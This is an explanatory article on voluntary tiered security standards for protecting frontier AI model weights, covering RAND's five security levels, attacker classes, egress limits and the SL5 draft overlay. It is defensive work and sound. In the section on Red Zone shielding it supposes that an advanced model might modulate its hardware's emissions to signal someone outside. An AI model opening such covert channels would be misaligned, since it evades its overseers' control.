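# Voluntary tiered security standards for frontier AI model weights and deployments

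## What the tiers protect and what makes them voluntary

A tiered security standard for frontier AI sorts security requirements into levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below it. An AI company chooses which level to work towards, and in most cases no law compels the choice. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Most of these standards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scale. Its five levels run from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the most capable states.

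### What a thief gets

A model's weights are very large tables of numbers, which training adjusts until they turn a question into a useful answer. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that most copies were in data centres full of specialised chips, but that some researchers still kept copies on their own laptops.

Producing the weights is the expensive part, and a thief avoids that expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and by December 2026 ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) put the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. A thief might be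 able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

Stolen weights can also be used without the developer's safeguards. Filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, is part of the weights, but Thiergart points out that whoever holds them can remove it. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company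 Mistral in 2024.

A rival would also want the training data and the research ideas, but weights are easier to defend. The think tank IAPS observes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. Moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is also hard, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the raw numbers. Research ideas have neither advantage. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away, so they built a separate set of five levels for research ideas.

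### Theft, misuse and open weights

Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests to the developer's servers without giving them the weights. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models this way to keep control of the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. If a user misuses the model, for example by tricking it into helping with a crime, the developer still has the logs and can close the account or tighten the filter. These controls don't apply to someone who steals the weights and runs the model independently.

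RAND's study excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, so a high security level is not evidence that a company's public chatbot refuses dangerous requests. However, an attacker can also use the ordinary interface to copy a model, for instance by distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's answers. RAND does count distillation as a method of attack, because the result mimics the protected weights even though the attacker never broke in.

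Some developers publish their weights, which lets anyone with suitable servers run and modify the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese open-weight families such as Qwen and DeepSeek as the usual starting point for developers who want to do this. Protecting weights serves no purpose once they are public, so RAND excludes such models. Until release, however, the weights are as closed as any others. The important decision is whether to publish, and RAND advises developers to make it by asking whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

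Even if developers followed a tiered standard perfectly, it would cover only some frontier models, because a developer that publishes its weights falls outside the standard without breaking any of its rules.

### The vocabulary of graded standards

Suppose bicycle locks come in bronze, silver and gold, and each higher grade holds out longer against a thief with better tools.

| Term | Meaning | For the lock |
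|---|---|---|
| Tier, or security level | One step in an ordered set of security requirements | Gold |
| Control | A single security requirement | The shackle must withstand a bolt cutter of a given size |
| Baseline | A standard set of controls | Everything that a gold lock must have |
| Overlay | What a special use adds to a baseline or changes in it | Extra requirements for locks on cargo bikes |
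| Assurance | The grounds for believing that a control exists and works | Test records for locks bought in ordinary shops |
| Self-assessment | An organisation's own statement that it meets a tier | The maker prints "gold" on the box |
| Certification | An independent body's statement, after a check, that the organisation meets a tier | A test laboratory awards the gold mark |

Strength and assurance are separate. A buyer choosing between a lock that its maker calls gold and a lock that a laboratory has certified as silver is trading strength against assurance, and there may be no right answer.

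The US government already uses baselines for its computer security. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains three security baselines, for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. NIST grades a system by how much harm its failure would do, whereas RAND grades it by the attacker it can withstand. An AI company has to judge both how dangerous its model is and who is likely to attack it.

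An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular community. According to NIST's glossary entry for *overlay*, the community's members can add, modify or eliminate controls, and the result may be stricter or looser than the original. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) presents its draft requirements for RAND's top level as an overlay on NIST's catalogue of controls, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see what SL5 would add. Because it is an overlay, the draft is incomplete on its own, and most controls from existing high-security baselines still apply.

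RAND observes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels in recent years and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This flexibility suits a firm that bears its own losses. It works less well where a breach would harm everyone else, because two companies can follow the same framework and reach very different ideas of what "secure" means. With fixed levels, a security team may work through the list and neglect whatever is specific to its own systems. RAND chose a more prescriptive approach, but says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

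### Four senses of "voluntary"

People use the word for arrangements that bind a company to very different degrees.

A policy is voluntary in the loosest sense when a company writes it and can later change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both base the safeguards a model must have on what the model can do, and RAND calls such documents voluntary.

An industry standard such as the SL5 draft is voluntary in that anyone may adopt it but nobody has to. The SL5 Task Force, which publishes the draft, is a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. A company does not write the standard itself, but it still chooses whether to follow all of it, part of it or none of it.

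A third arrangement is a government scheme that companies may join. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register (2026) printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told US agencies to design a framework under which developers could ask the government to determine whether a model has advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence or preclearance. The scheme examines models and sets no security tiers for companies, but it shows what "voluntary" can mean when a state runs the scheme. For example, the government need not show outsiders the terms. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains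 hidden* (2026) appeared. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the framework exempts open-weight models.

The last sense covers standards that nobody imposes but that contracts or laws later make hard to refuse. If every insurer demands a gold lock, gold is voluntary only for cyclists who can do without insurance. Federal agencies already use NIST's baselines to meet binding minimum requirements, while everyone else may use them "on a voluntary basis". IAPS wants a security standard for AI data centres partly because governments could then write it into procurement and export rules. Informal pressure can have a similar effect. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that joining the federal scheme may prove close to compulsory, because staying out could harm a company's reputation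 and draw national security scrutiny.

Some people want these standards to be mandatory. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a mandatory tiered standard, in which federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, much as the United States does for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens.

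In 2023, RAND published an interim report, and Anthropic and OpenAI issued their first policies. RAND (2024) announced the final study on 30 May 2024. The SL5 Task Force formed in March 2025 and released its draft standard in March 2026. The executive order followed in June 2026, RAND's levels for research ideas in July, and the unpublished federal framework in August. In December, the Financial Times reported ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

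### Three jobs for one tier

Engineers use a tier as a target. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate their draft on work that takes years, such as constructing secure buildings and persuading chip makers to add protective features, because no company can do it quickly once the need is clear. The Task Force wants AI companies to have "optionality", meaning the ability to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. A tier succeeds as a target if the defences are built and would withstand the attackers they are meant for.

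In a company's policy, each tier ties a level of protection to a capability threshold, which is a stated level of model ability. The company commits to having that protection in place when a model reaches the threshold. RAND found in 2024 that such policies had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its own security levels as a rough blueprint. The success of such a policy depends on what the company does if a model reaches the threshold before the protection is ready.

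IAPS also expects a standard to let companies signal their security to investors, insurers and customers, who cannot inspect the data centre themselves. A company's claim to meet a tier serves this purpose as long as they believe it.

A voluntary tier can make a company look secure without making its model weights harder to steal, because outsiders respond to the label and the label can be wrong. The company may have graded itself generously, or put every listed control in place but left open a route of attack that was not on the list. Even honest experts may disagree about a grade, since RAND calls judging which real systems meet which requirements a challenging and sometimes controversial task. Experience does not reliably correct the error either. A company whose weights have been copied still has them, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone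 discovers them. The company could keep a respected rating and its customers' confidence throughout that time.

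## The five RAND security levels and how they were derived

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) derived RAND's five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They sorted attackers into five classes, listed the routes to a model's weights, estimated each class's chance of success by each route, and chose a set of protective measures for each level.

Both the estimates and the choice of measures rest mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The AI company staff, nearly half of the group, know these systems better than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in how demanding each level is because the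 scale describes security at companies like theirs.

### Five classes of attacker

The study ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), a single scale that combines people, time, money, skill and existing access. Each OC class describes an operation, so the same intelligence agency can run routine operations at OC4 and a few top-priority ones at OC5.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Level meant to stop it |
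|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | SL3 |
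| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

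These figures are rough upper limits on a continuum. OC4 covers budgets up to about $10 million, and OC5 covers budgets up to $1 billion. On budget alone, a $50 million operation therefore counts as OC5, and a company at SL4 should not rely on stopping it. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

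OC3, the most mixed class, covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, meaning people who misuse legitimate access, willingly or under pressure. Insiders may have far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but the study groups the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The necessary measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

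An attack vector is a technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues list 38 of them in nine categories. Fifteen, in four categories, belong to ordinary cybersecurity: running unauthorised code, misusing employees' credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. Five are specific to AI, including distillation. Seven depend on physical access to buildings or equipment, and five on recruiting, pressuring or planting people. Three work through suppliers, and the remaining three involve intercepting data or reaching isolated networks.

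Before adding an attack vector to the list, RAND's researchers looked for evidence that it had succeeded in a real attack. Where they found no public evidence, they accepted either the word of several experts that such attacks had happened or a majority view that the technique was new but likely to work. The evidence for a few of the most advanced state techniques is therefore testimony that readers cannot check.

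A weakness to a single attack vector is usually enough to compromise an organisation's security, so extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software defences are little help if an employee takes a bribe to copy the weights.

### Estimating each attacker's chances

Each class of attacker has a score from 1 to 5 for every vector, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. One row of the table covers weaknesses in the machine-learning stack, the software a company uses to train and run its models.

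| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of success | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

An amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and exploiting such a weakness, while the strongest state has more than an 80% chance. RAND used this contrast in its press release.

Each percentage refers to the chance that a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class would succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a state has an 80% chance of stealing the model.

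The scores help to decide which security level a defence belongs to. A defence against a particular vector starts at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. For the machine-learning stack, amateurs score 1 and OC2 attackers score 2, so the defences start at SL2.

A score of 1 can still leave a considerable risk, because it covers any chance of success up to 20% and many amateurs may try. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but their cut-off applies only to a single attempt.

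The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores and finally discussed them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The researchers also set aside opinions that known cases contradicted. The table does not show how much the experts disagreed about each score.

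Experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes, and more about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence than about ordinary cyberattacks. Most agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about the AI-specific vectors. The study marks seven of the 38 vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very rapidly, and its scores describe what was feasible in 2024.

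They may also be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a study of public cases would miss them.

### What each level adds

The scoring rule produces very uneven steps. Ten vectors score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest step is at OC3, with organised groups and insiders. The step from OC4 to OC5 adds only one vector, a military takeover. The odds still change between those two levels, as OC5 has the top score on 20 vectors and OC4 on nine, but the rule doesn't reflect how far above 1 a score is.

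The rule alone therefore cannot explain most of what SL5 adds to SL4. RAND (2024) says it settled the benchmarks, its term for the set of measures at each level, through repeated consultation with experts. The benchmarks also take into account how measures interact and how many layers of defence a system needs. The study is also inconsistent about how many vectors only states can use. It gives "about a dozen" in the summary and eight in a later chapter, while its table contains nine.

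Each benchmark includes everything in the one below it. SL1 is roughly the security a company gets from modern commercial products and a standard cloud provider. Employees need more than a password to reach anything sensitive, and the company encrypts the weights and logs access to them. It normally installs software updates within two weeks, and its security team looks for flaws at least once a year.

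At SL2 the company keeps weights on servers, never on laptops. Staff need a physical security key to work with the weights, and qualified people are on call day and night to respond to a breach. An accredited outside organisation must review the system and try to break into it before the company considers it secure. Researchers may make extra copies on other servers if the same protections apply. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

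At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access or abilities. It stores the weights in a few central places, and even authorised staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. One option is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. In RAND's example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but 50 researchers working together would need only 20 months. RAND therefore also suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts. A compressed or partial copy might be good enough for a thief, so the company should set the cap well below the level needed to prevent theft of a full copy.

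SL3 also calls for a programme to detect insider threats, an elite outside team that plays the attacker, and two independent layers of security.

At SL4 the company no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Hardware enforces the egress limit. Confidential computing, which processes data inside a sealed part of a chip, protects the weights while the model is running. The number of independent layers rises to four. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity and gives its security team the authority to resist pressure from other departments. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do.

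At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for those in production use. The benchmark requires eight independent security layers and protection equivalent to US government requirements for top-secret information. Software and hardware may come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair it, even if this prolongs the outage.

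### What was feasible in 2024

Nevo and colleagues recommended eight urgent measures, none of which frontier companies had yet implemented comprehensively:

- a security plan that concentrates on theft of the weights
- central storage for all copies
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that make the weights harder to copy
- insider-threat programmes
- several layers of defence
- outside testers who realistically simulate the relevant attackers
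- confidential computing

They judged most of these feasible within about a year if a company prioritized them, and said confidential computing was harder than the rest. But in its press release, RAND described all the measures it listed, including confidential computing, as feasible within a year.

Achieving SL5, by contrast, was "currently not possible". Customers reach most commercial models over the internet, and RAND did not believe off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. Companies would need new equipment, such as a device that holds the weights and runs the model without releasing them. Nevo and colleagues suggested that developing and installing the critical measures might take five years, and doubted this would happen unless someone asked for it. They thought a company would probably need help from the national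 security community to implement all of SL5.

### From measures to outcomes

Each level is defined by the attacks a system is meant to stop. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders. The wording for SL5 is weaker, and says a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The benchmarks, however, are lists of security measures, and the study has no data on how often companies with those measures stop these attackers.

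The feasibility scores cannot fill this gap, because they are generally based on a target with SL1 security. An OC3 attacker's estimated chance of success against such a company's machine-learning software is 60–80%. The study does not estimate how far the SL3 measures would reduce that chance.

Better data would be hard to collect because few companies develop frontier models, OC5 operations are rare, and victims may not discover them for years. RAND cites severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, which show that heavy investment in security can fail. But RAND does not place these organisations on its scale, so the breaches are weak evidence about any particular level.

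The experts also disagreed about how much protection the measures would provide. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, which would make the large extra expense of SL4 and SL5 wasteful. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case no company could provide the protection that SL5 is meant to guarantee.

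The experts also disagreed about individual measures. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access, perhaps to a few dozen, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. They debated egress limits heatedly, with supporters calling them extremely useful and critics saying that they didn't work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. In general, the experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones provide most of the protection. A company that has adopted nine-tenths of a benchmark's measures therefore cannot tell from the list how much the missing ones matter.

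RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, which is consistent with this evidence. It intended the benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions and expected to correct them over time.

According to RAND, a benchmark can help identify a company whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect at a given level, and which may therefore be vulnerable to that level's attackers. It is a much less reliable guide to whether a company with every listed measure would keep those attackers out. Another company might achieve the same protection with different measures. Anyone who reads a rating on the scale, such as those the Financial Times reported for OpenAI and Anthropic, needs to know whether the assessors checked a list or tested how well the defences worked.

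### Levels for research ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues matched their insight security levels for research ideas, ISL1 to ISL5, to the same five classes of attacker. They list 44 attack vectors and count 38 as inherited and six as new. The inherited set differs from the original 38 in that it omits distillation, for example. Five of the six new vectors concern what people reveal when someone watches them work, draws them into conversation or approaches them after they have left the company.

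Know-how is harder to contain than a file of model weights. An egress limit of one gigabyte would let out only a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, but a gigabyte can hold hundreds of thousands of pages of text, and an important idea may fit on one page. The experts at RAND's workshop said that an overheard phone call could have leaked the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A company also cannot keep ideas only on servers, as SL2 requires for weights, because researchers need them in code, documents and discussions. Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique from how a product behaves.

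A stolen idea is less immediately useful than a stolen model, because the thief still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. But a thief who has them can apply the idea to successive generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

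The main defence for ideas is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, sensitivity labels and spot checks on employees. At ISL4, the company shields rooms against electronic eavesdropping, restricts international travel and requires staff to report relationships. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected ideas and includes on-site living quarters. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas.

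This framework also rests on expert judgement, from 20 participants. They rated both the attacks and the defences, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. The scoring therefore accounts for the effect of the defences, but both sets of ratings are still opinions. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

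The experts disagreed less about whether the highest levels would be expensive than about when the expense was justified. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this restriction particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

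## Turning a security level into a list of requirements

An engineer can't build from an instruction such as "hardware must enforce the egress limit" alone. A standard also has to specify which data flows the limit covers, how fast they may run, and how often to test the device that enforces the limit.

### Choices in writing a standard

A requirement can state an outcome, such as "No attacker can copy the weights in under a year", or prescribe a control, such as "Put two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites". An outcome lets a company look for the cheapest method, but it is hard to check, especially against attackers as rare as OC5. An assessor could check the encryption devices in an afternoon, but a company that passes may have left another route to the weights open.

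Each of RAND's levels specifies both the attackers it should stop and measures for stopping them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their levels for research ideas "conditional rather than prescriptive". The levels describe what a company would probably need to protect a given idea from a given class of attacker, and leave the company to decide which ideas deserve that protection.

RAND's levels are also cumulative, so a company at SL3 has already done part of the work for SL4. Moving up one level at a time works well for controls that a company can add whenever it likes, such as two-person approval for access to weights. It works less well for buildings and chips, because a company can't easily put a continuous metal shield around a finished data hall or add a security feature to a chip it already owns. A company that expects to need SL5 may do better to design for it from the start.

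Writers of a standard must also decide whether to start afresh or build an overlay on an existing catalogue. The European standards organisation ETSI wrote a separate specification for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification groups requirements by function, such as access control and incident response, and prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine. An overlay is quicker for security staff and auditors to learn, but it inherits the existing catalogue's assumptions.

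### How industrial engineers grade security

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the computers that run factories and power plants, also grades security by type of attacker. Its first level covers casual or accidental violations, and its second covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. The third covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and the fourth covers those with extensive resources and high motivation. These four levels don't correspond to RAND's, although both scales use the abbreviation SL.

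The most useful idea in IEC 62443 for AI companies is its distinction between three kinds of security level that people tend to merge. The target level is what the owner has decided a system needs. The capability level is what a product can support when configured properly. The achieved level is what the installed system actually provides.

Suppose an AI company plans for SL4 and buys chips with every feature SL4 requires, but its engineers leave memory protection switched off because it slows training. The company could truthfully say that it is working towards SL4 and that its hardware supports it. A customer could not learn from either statement how hard the weights are to steal today. RAND's scale has no separate terms for working towards a level, having hardware that supports it, and meeting it, so a bare claim of "SL4" could mean any of the three.

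IEC 62443 also divides a plant into zones, each with its own target level. Within a zone, engineers can set the level separately for seven kinds of requirement, including data confidentiality and the availability of resources. An AI company might want the highest level of confidentiality for its weights but accept a lower level of availability, because it can recover from a day's outage but cannot recall a stolen model.

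### What existing standards miss

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogue of controls, to identify where their assumptions fail in a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It found that many controls still apply but that none of the most common standards was designed for this setting.

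Ordinary data centres concentrate their defences at the border, where equipment inspects incoming and outgoing traffic. In a training cluster, enormous volumes of data flow between the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the AI calculations, and nothing inspects the traffic inside that network. The Foundation also found weak coverage of the management network, which administrators use to restart and update servers remotely. An attacker who takes it over may be able to spread through a whole cluster.

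Another gap is checkpoints, the snapshots of a model that engineers save during training so that a failure doesn't force them to start again. Each one is a portable copy of the model. The company can't realistically save fewer of them, because failures are frequent. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failure can halt a training run of several weeks. The company therefore has to protect a growing collection of copies.

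The Foundation recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and adding overlays for AI. As part of its own preparatory work, NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's analysis in July 2026 as the initial public draft of Special Publication 800-239, which was open for comment until 25 September. The draft adapts earlier NIST guidance for supercomputers and divides a data centre's computing environment into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Its recommendations include logging customers' queries to detect distillation, using chips that verify software before it runs, and requiring human approval before a model goes into production.

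SP 800-239 contains no tiers, so a company cannot claim a level under it. It also leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. It mentions egress limits only as an option for "some high-security AI data centers" and gives no figure for them. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines. Its ideas may still have influence before then, since the law-firm note *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says they could reach federal procurement rules and commercial practice.

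Two more detailed documents may be on the way. NIST's (2026) agenda for its workshop on 22 and 23 July lists a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" by Jair Aguirre of RAND, and one called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" by Tomlinson of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agenda gives no requirements for either. The title of the RAND talk is notable because RAND said in 2024 that its levels were not a complete standard. CAISI's framework may be the wider effort that SP 800-239 refers to, but the title alone isn't enough to confirm this.

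IAPS recommends writing a standard that starts with a baseline of current best practice and adds protection against leading states later. The SL5 Task Force started with the highest security level instead.

### How the SL5 draft fills in NIST's blanks

Many controls in NIST's catalogue contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. Version 0.1 of the SL5 overlay by Thiergart and colleagues covers about 40 controls and fills in some of the blanks.

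| NIST's control | What NIST leaves open | What the SL5 draft specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Install double-door entry chambers | Where | Every entrance to and exit from a protected area |
| Use a variety of technologies | For which components | Encryption devices on links between sites, at least two from different suppliers |
| Test whether data can leak out | How often | Nothing, so the company decides |

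The last row matters most to anyone reading a claim of compliance. Where the draft leaves a value blank, a company sets its own, and it complies whether that value is lenient or strict.

Thiergart and colleagues plan to complete the draft by building on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, but they have not yet mapped the draft to it. About ten of the draft's supply-chain controls consist mostly of references to an existing NIST publication.

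The design is intended for an AI company that is close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Under this assumption, the company could plausibly cut the model off from the internet, which would be much harder if the model served millions of customers. The business cost of isolation is still considerable.

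### The isolated network and its enclaves

The draft puts model development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections. The network can link several sites, including offices, but every machine on it must be in a "Red Zone", a secure area that follows the US intelligence community's construction rules for rooms holding highly classified information. Red Zones have soundproof walls and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff may not bring in wireless devices or hold video calls there.

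The shielding weakens the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. A capable state may be able to use these signals to reconstruct what a computer is processing. Thiergart and colleagues require racks that hold the most sensitive systems to reduce the signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. They add that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to communicate with someone outside.

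The isolated network contains weight enclaves, smaller zones for the systems that work directly with protected weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't experiment there in an interactive programming session. Experiments that a model writes and runs itself take place elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges.

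Suppose a researcher in a Red Zone office asks a model to suggest an experiment. The model in the enclave produces a plan, which crosses the enclave's boundary to the wider isolated network, where a less capable model writes and runs the code. The weights never need to leave the enclave, but useful outputs such as this plan do, even though Thiergart and colleagues describe enclaves as air-gapped, meaning physically disconnected. They therefore put an egress limit on the boundary and treat this limit as the defence that should hold if the others fail.

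### The egress limit in numbers

The time a thief needs to copy the weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Copying one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

These figures are an illustration. Thiergart and colleagues give none, and list the exact thresholds among their open questions. They ask each company to choose a limit that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales", given the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The table also covers a copy that the thief has compressed to a quarter of its size, and the amount of plain text that could pass at each speed, assuming four bytes per token.

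| Limit | Full copy (1 TB) | Compressed copy (250 GB) | Text that fits through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 31 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 3,100 tokens per second |

A low bandwidth limit restricts an internal research group less than it might seem to. If each running copy of a model produced 50 tokens per second, 1 megabit per second would carry the output of about 600 copies. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to do more within the limit, such as discarding a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the answer.

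Whether 93 days is long enough depends on how soon the company would notice, and most intrusions by advanced attackers go unnoticed for years. To make a full copy take three years, a company would need a limit of about 85 kilobits per second. The stolen model might be outdated by then, so a shorter delay could still remove much of the reward.

As Thiergart and colleagues state, the calculation assumes that the weights are much larger than the output people need. It fails for a small but dangerous model. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a 100-gigabyte model would leave in just over nine days. The limit must also apply to all outgoing connections together, because two outlets with the same limit would halve the time.

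In practice, legitimate output would use up part of the allowance, which would slow a thief who has to share it. But a thief could hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, so the draft also calls for monitoring to detect hidden data and unusual traffic. The limit does not stop distillation, so Thiergart and colleagues list outputs as assets to protect.

### Training in several places at once

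The limit creates a serious problem for companies that train one model across several data centres. Each enclave must stay within a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly over a network. But the chips in a training run repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights, and a full set of corrections is roughly as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, one exchange for a one-terabyte model would take 93 days.

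Guo and Tomlinson describe the industry moving in the opposite direction. Microsoft, for example, links separate data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so they can train a model together in almost real time. Guo and Tomlinson see risks in this, including interception of the traffic between sites, but treat the practice as something to secure.

The SL5 draft instead requires staff to carry the data on encrypted physical media when a transfer exceeds the limit. Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative example, in which the sites train separately and exchange corrections once a day. They acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule.

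A courier who carries one terabyte a day moves data at an average of about 93 megabits per second, far above the illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second. A thief would have good reason to steal the disks, or the keys that decrypt them. The rule moves part of the risk from the network to the people and vehicles that carry the disks.

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the restriction is necessary, because they don't know whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If one can, companies could train across sites without couriers.

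### Chips that don't trust their own servers

An accelerator can compute only with unencrypted weights, which makes it an obvious target. It normally sits in a server, called the host, whose software controls it. The draft requires the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker has taken over the host.

The accelerator receives encrypted data and blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory before decrypting the data and doing the calculation. It encrypts the result before restoring the host's access. The accelerator must also encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, resist physical tampering and provide hardware attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of its identity and the code it is running.

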